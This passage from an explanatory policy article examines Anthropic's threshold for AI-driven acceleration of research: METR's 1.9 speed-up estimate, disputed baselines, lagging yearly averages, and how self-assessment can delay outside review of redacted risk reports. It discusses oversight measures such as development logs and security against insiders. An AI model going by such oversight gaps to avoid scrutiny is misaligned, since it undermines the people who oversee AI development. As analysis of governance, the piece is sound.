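2. It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

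Doubled progress means two years' worth of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, and Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up in labour suggests the difference could be large.

The second route matters because AI could greatly speed up research before it can replace every researcher. In May, METR criticised the argument in an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing this possibility.

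Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects and publish reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It recommends that any developer at this level make a strong case that state-backed attackers and malicious employees could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone, but it promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

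### A rule that depends on a disputed number

Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed its "early warning threshold". Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, thinks it already has.

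The first condition is the hard one to settle. METR's main estimate is 1.9, just short of two, and its interval leaves perhaps a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. The baseline matters as much as the measurement. The earlier average on Anthropic's index was about 15 points a year, so doubling it would require 30, just above the recent 29. But the policy refers to the fastest extended rate, which could be higher than the average. If that rate was 17 points a year, doubling it would require 34, and the recent 29 would be well short.

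The second condition is easier to meet because it requires only plausibility, and METR tentatively attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to progress speeding up further over the next year.

Anthropic decides whether it has met both conditions, and it also bears the burden of the measures that follow. The policy requires an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers models above the threshold, but Anthropic first has to conclude that the models are above it. So a disagreement about the number could delay the review that might settle the disagreement. In this case METR reviewed the report anyway, and the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also request a review. But METR could not publish most of its best evidence, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

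Anthropic has also changed the rule. It introduced a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration in March 2025, and at one point used the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024 as the baseline. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists another update to the threshold since the previous report. A fixed historical baseline is cruder than the current one but leaves less to argue about once the results are in.

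A yearly average also lags behind the current pace. If the pace of research rises steadily from normal to three times normal over a year, the average for that year is twice normal. A company that waits for the yearly average to reach twice normal will act when the pace has already tripled. The words "or expects" allow Anthropic to act sooner, but an expectation is even easier to dispute than a measurement.

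A better rule would name the index, the models and the baseline in advance, and specify what to do when the estimate is uncertain. For example, the measures would apply now if they took effect when the top of METR's interval reached two, but not if they took effect only when the bottom did. Precautions that take little effort, such as keeping logs, could use the first test, and more disruptive ones, such as delaying a model, could use a stricter one. Earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding measures may also be sensible, according to the policy.
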